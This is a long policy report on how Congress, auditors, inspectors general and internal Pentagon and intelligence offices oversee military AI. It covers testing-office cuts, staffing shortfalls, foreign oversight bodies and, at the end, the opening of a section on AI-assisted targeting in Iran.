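The last steps may happen mostly in private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the previous year's final text without a formal conference and released it on December 8 as an amendment to an unrelated bill. If they do this again, a few people could keep, weaken or drop the AI rules, and other members would have little time to read the text before voting on the whole act.

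### Reports, letters and audits

The committees ask for a lot of information, but the public record shows much less about what they receive. The first yearly list of reviewed autonomous weapons was due in December 2025 and is not public. A report on the department's plans for the most advanced AI is due to the defense committees by January 31, 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

The committees may have received a report even if no public copy can be found. But the department has very likely delivered some reports late, since Congress tied the secretary's travel money to overdue ones. The Senate's 2026 bill would also repeal some existing reporting requirements, which could help if it removes reports nobody reads and leaves staff more time for the useful ones.

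Press reports in June 2026 described the Pentagon using AI to write reports that Congress requires. This could reduce delays, and a carefully checked AI draft may be no worse than one written by a tired official. But a required report is useful partly because someone has to investigate the question and vouch for the answer. A language model can write a fluent account of a testing program from old documents even if nobody has looked at the program recently. If the report is about military AI, the committees would also be relying on one AI system to learn about others. They could reasonably ask the department to disclose how it used AI and to name an official who checked the facts.

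Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does not answer to the president. Its work on military AI resembles that of the inspectors general. In March 2022 it found that the Defense Department's AI strategies were incomplete and that the department had no high-level plan for finishing an inventory of its AI projects. In June 2023 it reported that the department lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI, although private companies it consulted had identified issues such guidance should cover.

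The department generally agreed with these recommendations but was slow to act on them. It published a new strategy in November 2023, but the inspector general found that the plan for carrying it out was delayed. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 required department-wide guidelines for acquiring AI models, as LawAI, a legal research group, notes. That was two and a half years after the GAO had called for guidance on buying AI. Congress can thus make an auditor's recommendation compulsory, though the process can be slow.

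These reports examined plans, inventories and guidance, but none measured how often a fielded targeting model was wrong. The GAO has auditors with security clearances and could try to measure this if a committee asked, though it has less leverage over intelligence agencies. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

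The Senate committee's bill would also have the GAO study whistleblower protections in the department and assess its use of nondisclosure agreements. That work could show whether people who see an AI model fail are free to tell the committees.

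## What do the testing, responsible-AI and civil-liberties offices inside the agencies do?

Congress and the inspectors general often learn about an AI program after officials have made the main decisions. Other offices inside the agencies can step in while engineers are still building a system or commanders are deciding how to use it. These offices test weapons, set AI standards, check that weapons are lawful, protect privacy and try to reduce civilian deaths.

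Most of these offices can only advise. The main exceptions are the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who can hold up full production of a major weapon, and the lawyers who review new weapons. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration cut or redirected much of this oversight while setting up powerful new offices to buy autonomous weapons.

| Who | What they can demand | Can they stop a program? |
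|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI staff in the Department of Defense | Little, unless another rule or a contract requires it | No |
| Director of operational testing | Test plans and data | They can delay full production of a major weapon |
| Lawyers who review weapons | A description of the weapon and its intended use | Yes, if the weapon is unlawful |
| Civilian-harm staff | Reports and assessments of civilian deaths | No |
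| Civil-liberties officers | Information from their own agency | No |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records and interviews on counterterrorism programs | No |

### Five principles and a voluntary toolkit

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020:

- **Responsible.** People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
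- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data and documentation.
- **Reliable.** Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life.
- **Governable.** People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

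In June 2022, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for applying the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. It assigned 64 tasks to offices across the department. The Chief Digital and AI Office led much of this work, and in November 2023 it released a toolkit that helps AI project teams answer questions about a system's purpose, its likely failures and the people it could harm, and record their answers. A team building a vehicle detector might realize that it has no images of farm trucks, and collect some before soldiers rely on the tool.

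Because the toolkit was voluntary, the office had limited influence. Its staff could advise any team that wanted help, but they could demand documents only where another rule gave them a reason to. The best example is the senior review of autonomous weapons, which covers the ethical principles. The office helps with that review, so its objection could delay a weapon. The office had no similar way to delay a targeting aid that never entered the review.

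The office could count only on its power to advise. It had no general power to block another organization's AI. It could refuse to spend its own money on a project, but a military service with its own budget could go ahead anyway. The office's formal authority was also uncertain for its first two years because, as the inspector general found, its founding directive was still a draft.

### What the January 2026 memorandum changed

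In August 2025 the department made its AI office (CDAO) report to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology. In a strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" fighting force and told the office to act as a "Wartime CDAO" (Department of War, 2026).

One of the memorandum's seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The AI office must measure how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine which AI efforts get more money. The memorandum does not require a count of errors, so a widely used targeting tool could score well even if it were often wrong, unless its mistakes visibly hurt the mission.

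Several orders affect testing directly:

- Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The department must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

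The board's power is broad because many of the checks on military AI are internal policy. It can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons, but it might be able to waive the testing rules for a targeting aid. The memorandum doesn't explain whether the board could also set aside parts of Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver process. The 30-day goal leaves little time to test a model under realistic conditions before the next one arrives, although testers could start before a model's release if the supplier gave them early access.

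Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between an AI system's goals and its developers' intentions. He may have meant that, or only agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, he was telling staff that he would forgive imperfect alignment more readily than delay.

In the section on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He also orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. He neither mentions nor cancels the 2020 principles. In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful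 AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". This definition sensibly requires truthfulness and security but leaves out realistic testing and the ability to switch a system off.

There is a reasonable case for adopting new models quickly, since a soldier with a two-year-old model may get worse answers than a civilian with a phone, and some approvals add months without making anything safer. NSPM-11 later restored part of what Hegseth's definition left out.

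The department has kept some detailed rules too. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect in September. Each part of the department must identify the risks of an AI capability, verify before deployment that it performs well enough, and keep monitoring it. A human must approve AI-written changes to code that is critical to safety or security. Developers must also record which models and major datasets they used. The instruction calls for tools that detect "unintended bias", the concern behind the "equitable" principle that Hegseth had dismissed in his speech. Its weakness is that the organization that wants the software also decides whether it is good enough.

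In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress sought a more central check by requiring a team from across the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. This could be valuable if the team tests models itself. But the AI office, which Hegseth has told to measure speed, leads the team.

The department's research budget doesn't list the responsible-AI staff separately, so outsiders can't tell how many there were before the memorandum or how many remain.

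### The director of operational testing

Operational testing means trying out a weapon in realistic conditions, with ordinary troops and a simulated enemy. The military services have their own agencies for this. After scandals about weapons that failed in the field or in tests, Congress created a director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 to oversee those agencies.

By law, a service can't begin operational testing of a major program until the director approves the test plan in writing. It can't move to full production until the testing is complete and the director has reported on whether the weapon works. The director also has a legal right to the department's test data. But the secretary can still buy a weapon after a bad report, so the director's main power is to make sure that the secretary and Congress know about the weapon's problems beforehand.

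The Sergeant York, one of the weapons that helped prompt the 1983 law, was an Army anti-aircraft gun with a computer that identified and ranked targets, an early form of automated targeting. It performed poorly in realistic tests, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in 1985. The testers couldn't cancel it themselves, but their results made it very hard to justify.

### Fewer testers and less money

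Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office on May 27, 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to its statutory functions, with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center. CBS News reported that the institute then decided to shrink its workforce.

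The sources disagree about how large the office was before the order. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. A letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites auditors' figures of 126 authorized civilian positions before the order and 30 after it. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, adds up to 89 positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By that count, the office had regained about a quarter of the positions it lost.

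The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. An earlier letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office identifies one dropped program, a long-range assault aircraft that will replace some of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programs, or for kinds of weapons they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under the institute's contract stopped, and had less secure office space for classified work.

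The budget cuts came later than the staff cuts. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, but Congress provided almost as much for 2026 as for 2025. The administration then asked for a two-thirds cut for 2027. The figures below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | $136.2 million | $151.5 million | $101.4 million |
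| Live-fire testing | $109.6 million | $108.1 million | $11.0 million |
| Test activities and analyses | $102.9 million | $76.5 million | None |
| **Director's total** | **$348.7 million** | **$336.1 million** | **$112.4 million** |
| All defense research, development and testing | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |

The cut falls on the people who check the military services' tests and report the results to Congress, but the administration would still fund testing itself. It wants to raise spending on a central program for test facilities from $808 million to $1.15 billion, and asks for a separate $9 million for live-fire testing outside the director's budget. The services and program offices also pay for much of their own testing.

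Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the department's second opinions without making weapons less safe, since the services would still test them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes former senior officials who thought weapons might reach troops sooner, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. Both views may be right, because a service has good reason to find a fault that would kill its own troops but less reason to publicize that an expensive program is late or disappointing, or that a targeting tool fails in ways its troops won't notice.

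The greater danger for AI may be that programs avoid the director altogether. The office's strongest powers cover major programs, while the department often buys new technology through faster routes. One of these, the middle tier of acquisition, is for weapons that the department can prototype or field within about five years. According to the Warren letter, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the director's list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid testing requirements. The director may have even less oversight of a language model that the department buys as a commercial service.

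Congress has tried to protect the office. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job, though it sets no minimum. Lawmakers also ordered a report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of passing a spending law, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). BillSponsor lists a section on the office's deputy directors in the House's defense bill for 2027. Hegseth's order left room for only one senior civilian executive. GAO had asked whether the deputies should regain that rank, which had put them on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programs.

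The public can also see less of the office's work now. The office used to publish an annual report on the weapons it oversaw, but by July 31, 2026, all the unclassified reports had disappeared from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the Pentagon defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report, so the committees should still receive one. But independent engineers and reporters could use the public reports to find problems a busy committee had missed.

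### Legal reviews of weapons

Department policy requires a lawyer to review every new weapon before the military buys it. The lawyer asks whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, whether troops can aim it at a military target, and whether any treaty or other rule bans it. Officials may not buy a weapon that fails this review, so the lawyer can block a purchase.

However, the review is mainly about whether a weapon can be used lawfully. A drone that recognizes tanks correctly 90 percent of the time might pass because a commander could lawfully use it in an empty desert, even though it would be very dangerous in a town. The lawyer also depends on the testers for the 90 percent figure. Targeting software that only makes recommendations may not count as a weapon. In that case, the main legal check comes when a military lawyer advises the commander on a particular strike.

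In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and explained that he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks. The duty to review weapons did not change. But a reviewer's career depends on those senior posts, and a lawyer who knows why the last occupants were removed may hesitate to block a weapon the secretary wants.

### The staff who work to reduce civilian harm

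After several strikes that killed civilians by mistake, the Defense Department adopted an action plan in August 2022 to prevent such deaths and learn from them. It placed specialists in the military commands to advise on the people and buildings near a target. They could recommend that a commander choose a different weapon or wait, but could not stop a strike. The department also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past strikes and train commanders.

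Their work could also help to check AI, because investigations after strikes can reveal a model's mistakes. By comparing enough investigations, analysts could see, for example, that a model keeps confusing houses with weapons stores. Few other offices had the job of collecting this evidence across the department.

In March 2025, news organizations reported that the department planned to close the center and the Pentagon policy office for civilian harm. Congress had written the center into law, so the department can't lawfully abolish it without Congress, but it can leave the center with too few people to do much. Public documents don't show how many specialists remain, or whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has any, a question Senator Gallego asked in June 2026.

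### Civil-liberties officers and the privacy board

Congress requires the main intelligence and security agencies to have a privacy and civil liberties officer, who advises the head of the agency, looks into complaints and reports to Congress. The officer under the director of national intelligence must also ensure that new technology does not erode the protection of personal information. If the NSA wanted a language model to summarize intercepted calls, its officer could ask how long the agency would keep the summaries and who could search them for Americans' names. An agency must give its officer the information needed for this work, but does not have to take the officer's advice.

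In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to cut her office's staff by more than 40 percent. She did not say how many civil-liberties staff she would cut.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is more independent. It has five members from both parties and sits outside the agencies it examines, though still within the executive branch. It can read classified records and publish its conclusions, but it covers only counterterrorism. In its best-known success, a majority of the board concluded in 2014 that the NSA had no adequate legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that program the next year.

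President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member, too few for the board to act as a body. In May, a judge ruled that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The remaining member and the staff can still read files and write to agencies, but they can't issue a formal board report like the one that changed the phone-records program.

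### Who reviews the new drone offices?

The organizations that buy autonomous weapons have meanwhile grown quickly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the administration asked for more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons in 2027. That is over 600 times the request for the director of operational testing. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because drone programs pay for many of their own tests, but the director must also oversee the testing of ships, aircraft and missiles.

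Three bodies will direct much of this effort:

- **The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group** is the oldest of the three.
- **A portfolio manager for unmanned systems**, created on July 1, 2026, now directs that group and all other drone programs, along with their money. Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) carries the Pentagon's announcement. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, describes the change as part of Hegseth's effort to field weapons faster.
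- **Autonomous Warfare Command**, which Hegseth announced in September 2026, would bring the military's drone efforts under one four-star commander.

None of the three has its own public independent reviewer. A weapon that selects its own targets may still need the senior review under Directive 3000.09, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review for urgent military need. The portfolio manager reports to the deputy secretary, so the same official could be responsible both for fielding drones quickly and for deciding whether a drone may skip its main safety check. The three under secretaries who take part in the review also work under the deputy secretary.

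The director of operational testing could examine any drone program on the oversight list, but the Pentagon's announcement does not mention the director. The services' test agencies could also test the drones, and they have some independence because they are separate from the program offices whose weapons they test. It is less clear who will serve as the independent tester when a central office rather than a service runs the program.

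The new command poses the same problem. According to Vincent, the two officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth. They have deadlines for a commander nominee, due by January 7, 2027, and for new robotics career fields, but none for an independent testing office. By December 31, 2026, they must discuss with Congress the command's powers over buying weapons. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to their memo.

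Centralizing the work has advantages for oversight. Congress can question one official instead of several, and news of a faulty drone should spread faster between the services. In the December talks, the committees could also ask for an independent tester in exchange for granting the new powers.

### Why internal watchdogs depend on their bosses

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once led the civil-rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, has studied why such offices succeed or fail. In *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014), she uses the title phrase for offices whose job is to promote a value that is not central to their agency's mission. Congress often creates one when its members care about the value more than the agency does. Presidents also create them for their own political reasons.

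These offices mostly give advice and do not run operations. Schlanger argues that they are not automatically effective. Each needs well-designed tools, influence within the agency and a lasting commitment to the value it promotes, and both the influence and the commitment take continued effort to maintain.

The two can conflict. If a responsible-AI officer objects to a targeting tool every month, program managers may stop inviting the officer to meetings, and the objections will then have no effect. An officer who never objects will keep being invited but will do little good. The secretary's support can resolve this, because managers listen to an adviser the secretary trusts. But a new secretary can then weaken the office without abolishing it, by withdrawing that support. Hegseth, for example, changed the AI office's daily work without repealing the ethical principles.

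Schlanger's old office fared worse in March 2025, when Homeland Security dismissed most of its staff. Congress had required the office by law, as it had the director of operational testing and the center for civilian protection. The law kept all three in existence but not fully staffed. Hegseth's order limited the testing office to its statutory functions, so the office kept, at least on paper, every duty that Congress had written into law.

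Defenders of internal offices reasonably reply that insiders see programs earlier and in more detail than anyone else. An adviser can read a design before engineers build it and suggest a fix that takes an afternoon, while an inspector general's evaluation can take more than a year. Program managers may also speak more frankly to a colleague than to an auditor or a senator. When the advice works, no scandal follows, so the public record will understate how much good these offices do.

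This is a strong argument for having such offices and consulting them early. It does not show that they are enough by themselves, because their early access depends on leaders who may not want their advice.

The clearest documented success by one of these offices involved ADVISE, a forerunner of today's AI systems that Homeland Security was developing in the mid-2000s. The software searched huge collections of data for patterns that might point to terrorists. In 2007 the department's own privacy office found that pilot projects had used real people's information without the privacy assessments the department required. The department suspended the pilots and then dropped the program, although it also cited the availability of cheaper commercial products as a reason.

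The privacy office succeeded partly because it could point to a required document that was missing. The federal law that requires this document does not apply to national security systems, so an officer who questions a military or intelligence AI program may have no such document to ask for. No responsible-AI, civilian-harm or civil-liberties office is publicly known to have stopped an AI program in the military or an intelligence agency.

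## Do the overseers have people who can examine an AI system?

Public records point to only a few overseer staff who can examine an AI system, most of them at GAO, Congress's auditor. None of the main overseers is known to publish how many of its staff have both a high security clearance and training in machine learning or data science. The shortage of qualified staff matters, but it isn't yet the main obstacle for some overseers, which either can't get access to the systems or haven't tried to test them.

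### What an examination involves

Suppose an inspector general wants to know whether a model that finds rocket launchers in satellite images is accurate enough to use near a town. The examiners would have to:

- run the model on images whose contents they already know, including hard cases such as farm trucks under tarpaulins, with the same version and settings that operators use;
- read the logs to see what the model recommended, what the operator decided and how long the decision took;
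- check the developer's test data, because a model scores too well if its test images also appeared in its training data;
- work out what earlier evaluations left out, such as cloudy weather or an unfamiliar region.

The last task often requires more statistics than computer science. For example, the developer might report that the model finds 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. In an area with 10 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, the model would flag nine or ten launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so more than nine in ten of its alerts would be wrong.

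Small tests can mislead too. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 images of civilian trucks, examiners can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate on such trucks is below about 1 percent. An auditor with some statistical training could spot either problem in a report, but it takes a specialist to run the model or judge whether an update has changed its behavior.

Secrecy slows all of this down. Examiners need the right clearance, admission to any special access program the model belongs to, a secure room to work in and an account on the model's network, such as SIPRNet, the military's main secret network, or JWICS, its top-secret intelligence network. They usually can't bring in a laptop or download a testing tool, because security staff must approve the software first.

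A large language model also needs powerful chips, so examiners may have to share machines with its users. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department lacked computing capacity (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). If the supplier only lets examiners send questions to the model, they can measure its answers but can't study how it produces them.

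### Counting the staff

| Overseer | Total staff | Staff who might examine AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Armed Services Committee | 53 | One aide in each party covers AI; training not public |
| House Armed Services Committee | 52 | Not public |
| Intelligence committees | No public count found | Not public |
| Department of Defense inspector general | More than 1,000 | Not public |
| Intelligence Community inspector general | Classified | Not public |
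| GAO | 3,353 budgeted for 2026 | 15 in its Innovation Lab |

The number of cleared staff isn't public for any of these overseers. Many committee aides who work on defense or intelligence need clearances, but total staff is a poor guide to how many are cleared because it includes clerks and press officers.

*Majority Staff* (2026), a Senate Armed Services Committee directory that lists both parties' aides, shows that they are spread thinly. The Republican aide for AI covers eight other subjects, including cybersecurity, cloud computing and the radio spectrum. The Democratic aide for AI also covers microelectronics and medical research, and the Republican aide for test and evaluation also covers shipbuilding.

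Neither AI aide is likely to have time to test a model, because both cover so many other subjects. Generalists can still be good overseers. An aide who deals with cybersecurity every day will know many of the right questions to ask a software company, and experienced aides learn to notice when officials avoid a subject.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Committee Resolution No. 4* appoints 52 people, nearly half of them as "professional staff members". None of the job titles mentions data science or engineering, though a title doesn't show what someone studied.

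The defense inspector general has a far larger office, made up mainly of auditors, investigators and evaluators. In the memo opening its June 2026 follow-up on AI, the office asked officials to name a contact who knew the earlier reports and the department's AI policy and procedures. It did not ask for an engineer, but the follow-up was about policy, so this reveals little about whether the office could test a model.

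The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community gives the office's staff numbers only in its classified version. The office covers 18 intelligence organizations with about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel. In the six months to March 2026, it completed five audits and inspections and had 12 under way. None of the projects described in the report is about AI, although one concerns an unnamed sensitive program.

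GAO has the most visible technical staff. Its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Its members hold 41 doctorates, but the team's listed specialties include fields other than AI, such as microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. GAO's Innovation Lab has more relevant experience. Its 15 staff build data-science tools and help with GAO's reports on AI, and GAO (2026) describes the lab as a place to test new uses of AI. Much of that work is for GAO's own benefit, but people who test AI tools for auditors have many of the skills needed to test an agency's tools.

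The lab also produced a framework for auditing AI, with questions about a system's governance, data, performance and monitoring. In an older article in The Hill, a leader of the science team wrote that GAO was using the framework in audits and had trained more than 500 congressional staff in AI oversight. The framework and training are a sensible way for a few experts to help many generalists. An auditor with a good list of questions can find that a test is missing, but not that a test the developer ran was flawed.

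GAO as a whole is shrinking. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) asked Congress for enough money for GAO to employ 3,210 people, 10.2 percent fewer than it had at the end of fiscal year 2024.

### Who could help them?

Congress can also consult the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts explain military AI to members but have no power to audit it. Recent laws extend Congress's oversight to the military's AI workforce as well as its technology (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Fellowship programs such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year, but a fellow who needs a high-level clearance could spend much of that year waiting for it.

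In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81 percent of senior congressional aides said access to nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. The survey predates the growth of GAO's science team, so satisfaction may have improved.

Inspectors general can hire contractors. They already use accounting firms to audit intelligence agencies' finances, and they could use a specialist firm to test AI models. The harder part would be finding a firm that has staff with security clearances and doesn't also work for the agency or its AI suppliers.

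Borrowing experts from the Department of Defense would be difficult even if independence were not a concern. When GAO last checked on its recommendations in September 2025, the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, from the contracting-information service GovWin IQ, summarizes a later GAO review in which officials at the department and three civilian agencies said a shortage of data scientists and software engineers made it harder to understand risks and set performance measures. The Pentagon's operational testers do the most similar work, but the 2025 cuts reduced their number.

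### How much is there to examine?

About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when President Trump's second term began, according to a senior official quoted by Harper. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, and about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week, so officials presumably counted differently. Staff also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, in the platform's first six months, according to the Department of War (2026).

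Most of this is probably office work, and chatbots that draft emails don't all need to be audited. The more serious uses are harder to count. More than 100,000 people use Maven, the targeting system, according to another report by Harper. The department also plans to put frontier models, the most capable ones, on its secret and top-secret networks and in special access programs. The news aggregator goargulaainews (2026) lists eight companies with agreements to supply classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft.

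No public list shows how many AI programs run on those networks. The closest substitute is an unfinished Pentagon inventory from 2021, which listed 685 AI projects and left out classified ones.

The task is somewhat smaller than these numbers imply, because many programs use the same few commercial models. One careful examination of a model could reveal a fault that affects hundreds of programs. But a model that summarizes contracts well may be poor at ranking targets, because the instructions, data and users are different. Examiners would need to test each high-stakes use separately and could leave most other uses to ordinary supervisors.

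### Overseers abroad

Some allied countries have given their intelligence overseers technical staff, direct access to agency systems or both.

The Netherlands has two review bodies. One must approve the agencies' most intrusive methods before they use them. At least two of its three members must be experienced judges, and the third seat has gone to a technologist. The other body reviews what the agencies have done and can search their systems directly. In 2022 it examined software that automatically searches open sources, and concluded that Dutch law provided too few safeguards for tools that could access enormous collections of personal data. To reach this conclusion, which comes close to a finding about AI, the reviewers had to understand what the tools could do.

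The same year, Bert Hubert, the technologist on the approval body, resigned in protest at a bill that would have moved much of the technical scrutiny from before an operation to after it. An expert's influence therefore depended on the power to refuse approval as well as on understanding the technology.

Norway's oversight committee, which parliament elects, also employs technologists and searches the agencies' computer systems during inspections. This lets reviewers look for records they wouldn't have known to request.

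Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has inspectors and a legally required panel of scientific advisers. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had kept intercepted data without the required safeguards. But the commissioner learned of this from MI5, which had known about the risk for years. The panel had not helped uncover the problem because nobody outside MI5 knew where to look.

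Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) calls its approach "trust but verify". During the pandemic, it reported that it had checked agencies' claims by studying documents and meeting their experts, and was still developing a way to verify information independently. It has since begun a review of AI in national security, which was still in progress in December 2025, according to its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NSIRA's reviews took an average of 16 months in 2024–25. According to its *Departmental Plan* for 2026–27, it has 85 staff and expects to lose about 12 positions by 2028–29, while the technical side of the work of the agencies it reviews grows "at great speed".

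New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security, Brendan Horsley, has finished a review of AI use at the country's two intelligence agencies. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarizes his classified report. He found that the agencies had been cautious. They used AI for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for human analysts, and neither agency let it make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. But guidance was scattered across the agencies' document systems, and some records did not explain the risks well enough.

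Horsley prepared by publishing a study of AI rules and oversight in August 2024, then examined how the agencies approved and used their systems. The public summary describes no tests of a model, and its criticisms are about documents, much like those of the American inspectors general. In it, Horsley does answer whether staff base decisions on AI, which the American inspectors general have not done in public. Horsley is also discussing with the agencies how their AI can be built to support independent oversight while adoption is still early. It is much easier to add a log or a user account for reviewers before thousands of people depend on a system.

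The foreign evidence supports giving overseers direct access more clearly than it supports giving them technical staff. The Dutch review is the best sign that both help, but it is only one case, and it concerned search tools, not a modern language model.

### Is expertise the real obstacle?

The NSA's phone-records program is a strong argument for hiring experts. From 2006, a court let the agency collect Americans' phone records on the condition that staff search them only with numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. In 2009, the court learned that software had been comparing new records every day with a list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met that standard. The NSA explained that nobody had a complete technical understanding of the system. The judges had a right to accurate information, but they had no engineers of their own to check the agency's description.

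*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a more recent example, a memo in which the Army's chief technology officer called a new battlefield communications system a "black box" and warned that the Army couldn't control who had access to what. The Army says it has since mitigated the problems. In this case a technologist with access to a system found a specific and dangerous fault, and the inspectors general's public reports on AI contain no findings of that kind. Toh also argues that licensing Maven from Palantir gives the military less reason to develop this kind of technical knowledge itself.

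For the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, however, access is the more immediate problem. The office has a legal right to records but reports that it "lacks organic technical access" to most of those held outside the office of the director of national intelligence. It must often request them from units that may have close ties to the people under investigation, or may even be led by them. It reported substantive delays and asked for secure systems that would let its staff retrieve records themselves. A newly hired data scientist would face the same delays.

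The overseers' choice of questions matters too. Congress gave the intelligence agencies a list of AI tasks in its authorization act for fiscal year 2023, and auditors then counted how many the agencies had finished. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found that the department was mainly responsible for two of 13 requirements and had met one of them. Most of the others depended on the director of national intelligence. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration had to wait for the director's office on 10 of 15 provisions. Of the remaining five, the Drug Enforcement Administration had completed four and the FBI three.

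Counting provisions doesn't require knowledge of machine learning, and experts given the same assignment might have produced much the same report. Such audits can still be useful. The Intelligence Community's inspector general says the office's earlier work on AI prompted several provisions in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. That act requires agency heads to track their AI's performance, including its efficacy, safety and lawfulness. Toh calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the canceled Biden rules, but it should at least produce records that an inspector general can request.

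Congress has had the clearest opportunity to ask harder questions, because GAO mostly examines what Congress wants examined. Lawmakers' requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, according to Brown. The Innovation Lab could probably help measure how often a Maven model is wrong, but no committee has publicly asked for this, though one may have asked in secret. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force urged the House Armed Services Committee to lead hearings on AI in national security, while recognizing that not all lawmakers are experts.

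Committee leaders also control much of what their staff can pursue. The watchdog group POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight* argues that the House Intelligence Committee's staff largely reflect the interests of its chair or senior minority member. A member worried about a particular AI model might therefore have no committee aide free to investigate it.

A lack of will therefore seems to be what first holds back the committees and GAO, while for the Intelligence Community's inspector general it seems to be a lack of access. Too little information is public to judge the defense inspector general, which has broad legal access but has not published a test of a model. Any of these offices would need specialists once it had a model to examine, but perhaps not many. The 12 inspectors general who oversee intelligence organizations already meet in a joint forum and could share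 a small team. As a modest precedent, the Intelligence Community's inspector general recently arranged security badges for 41 people from partner agencies so that they could work together on oversight.

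## What did the checks do when AI helped select targets in Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. One strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

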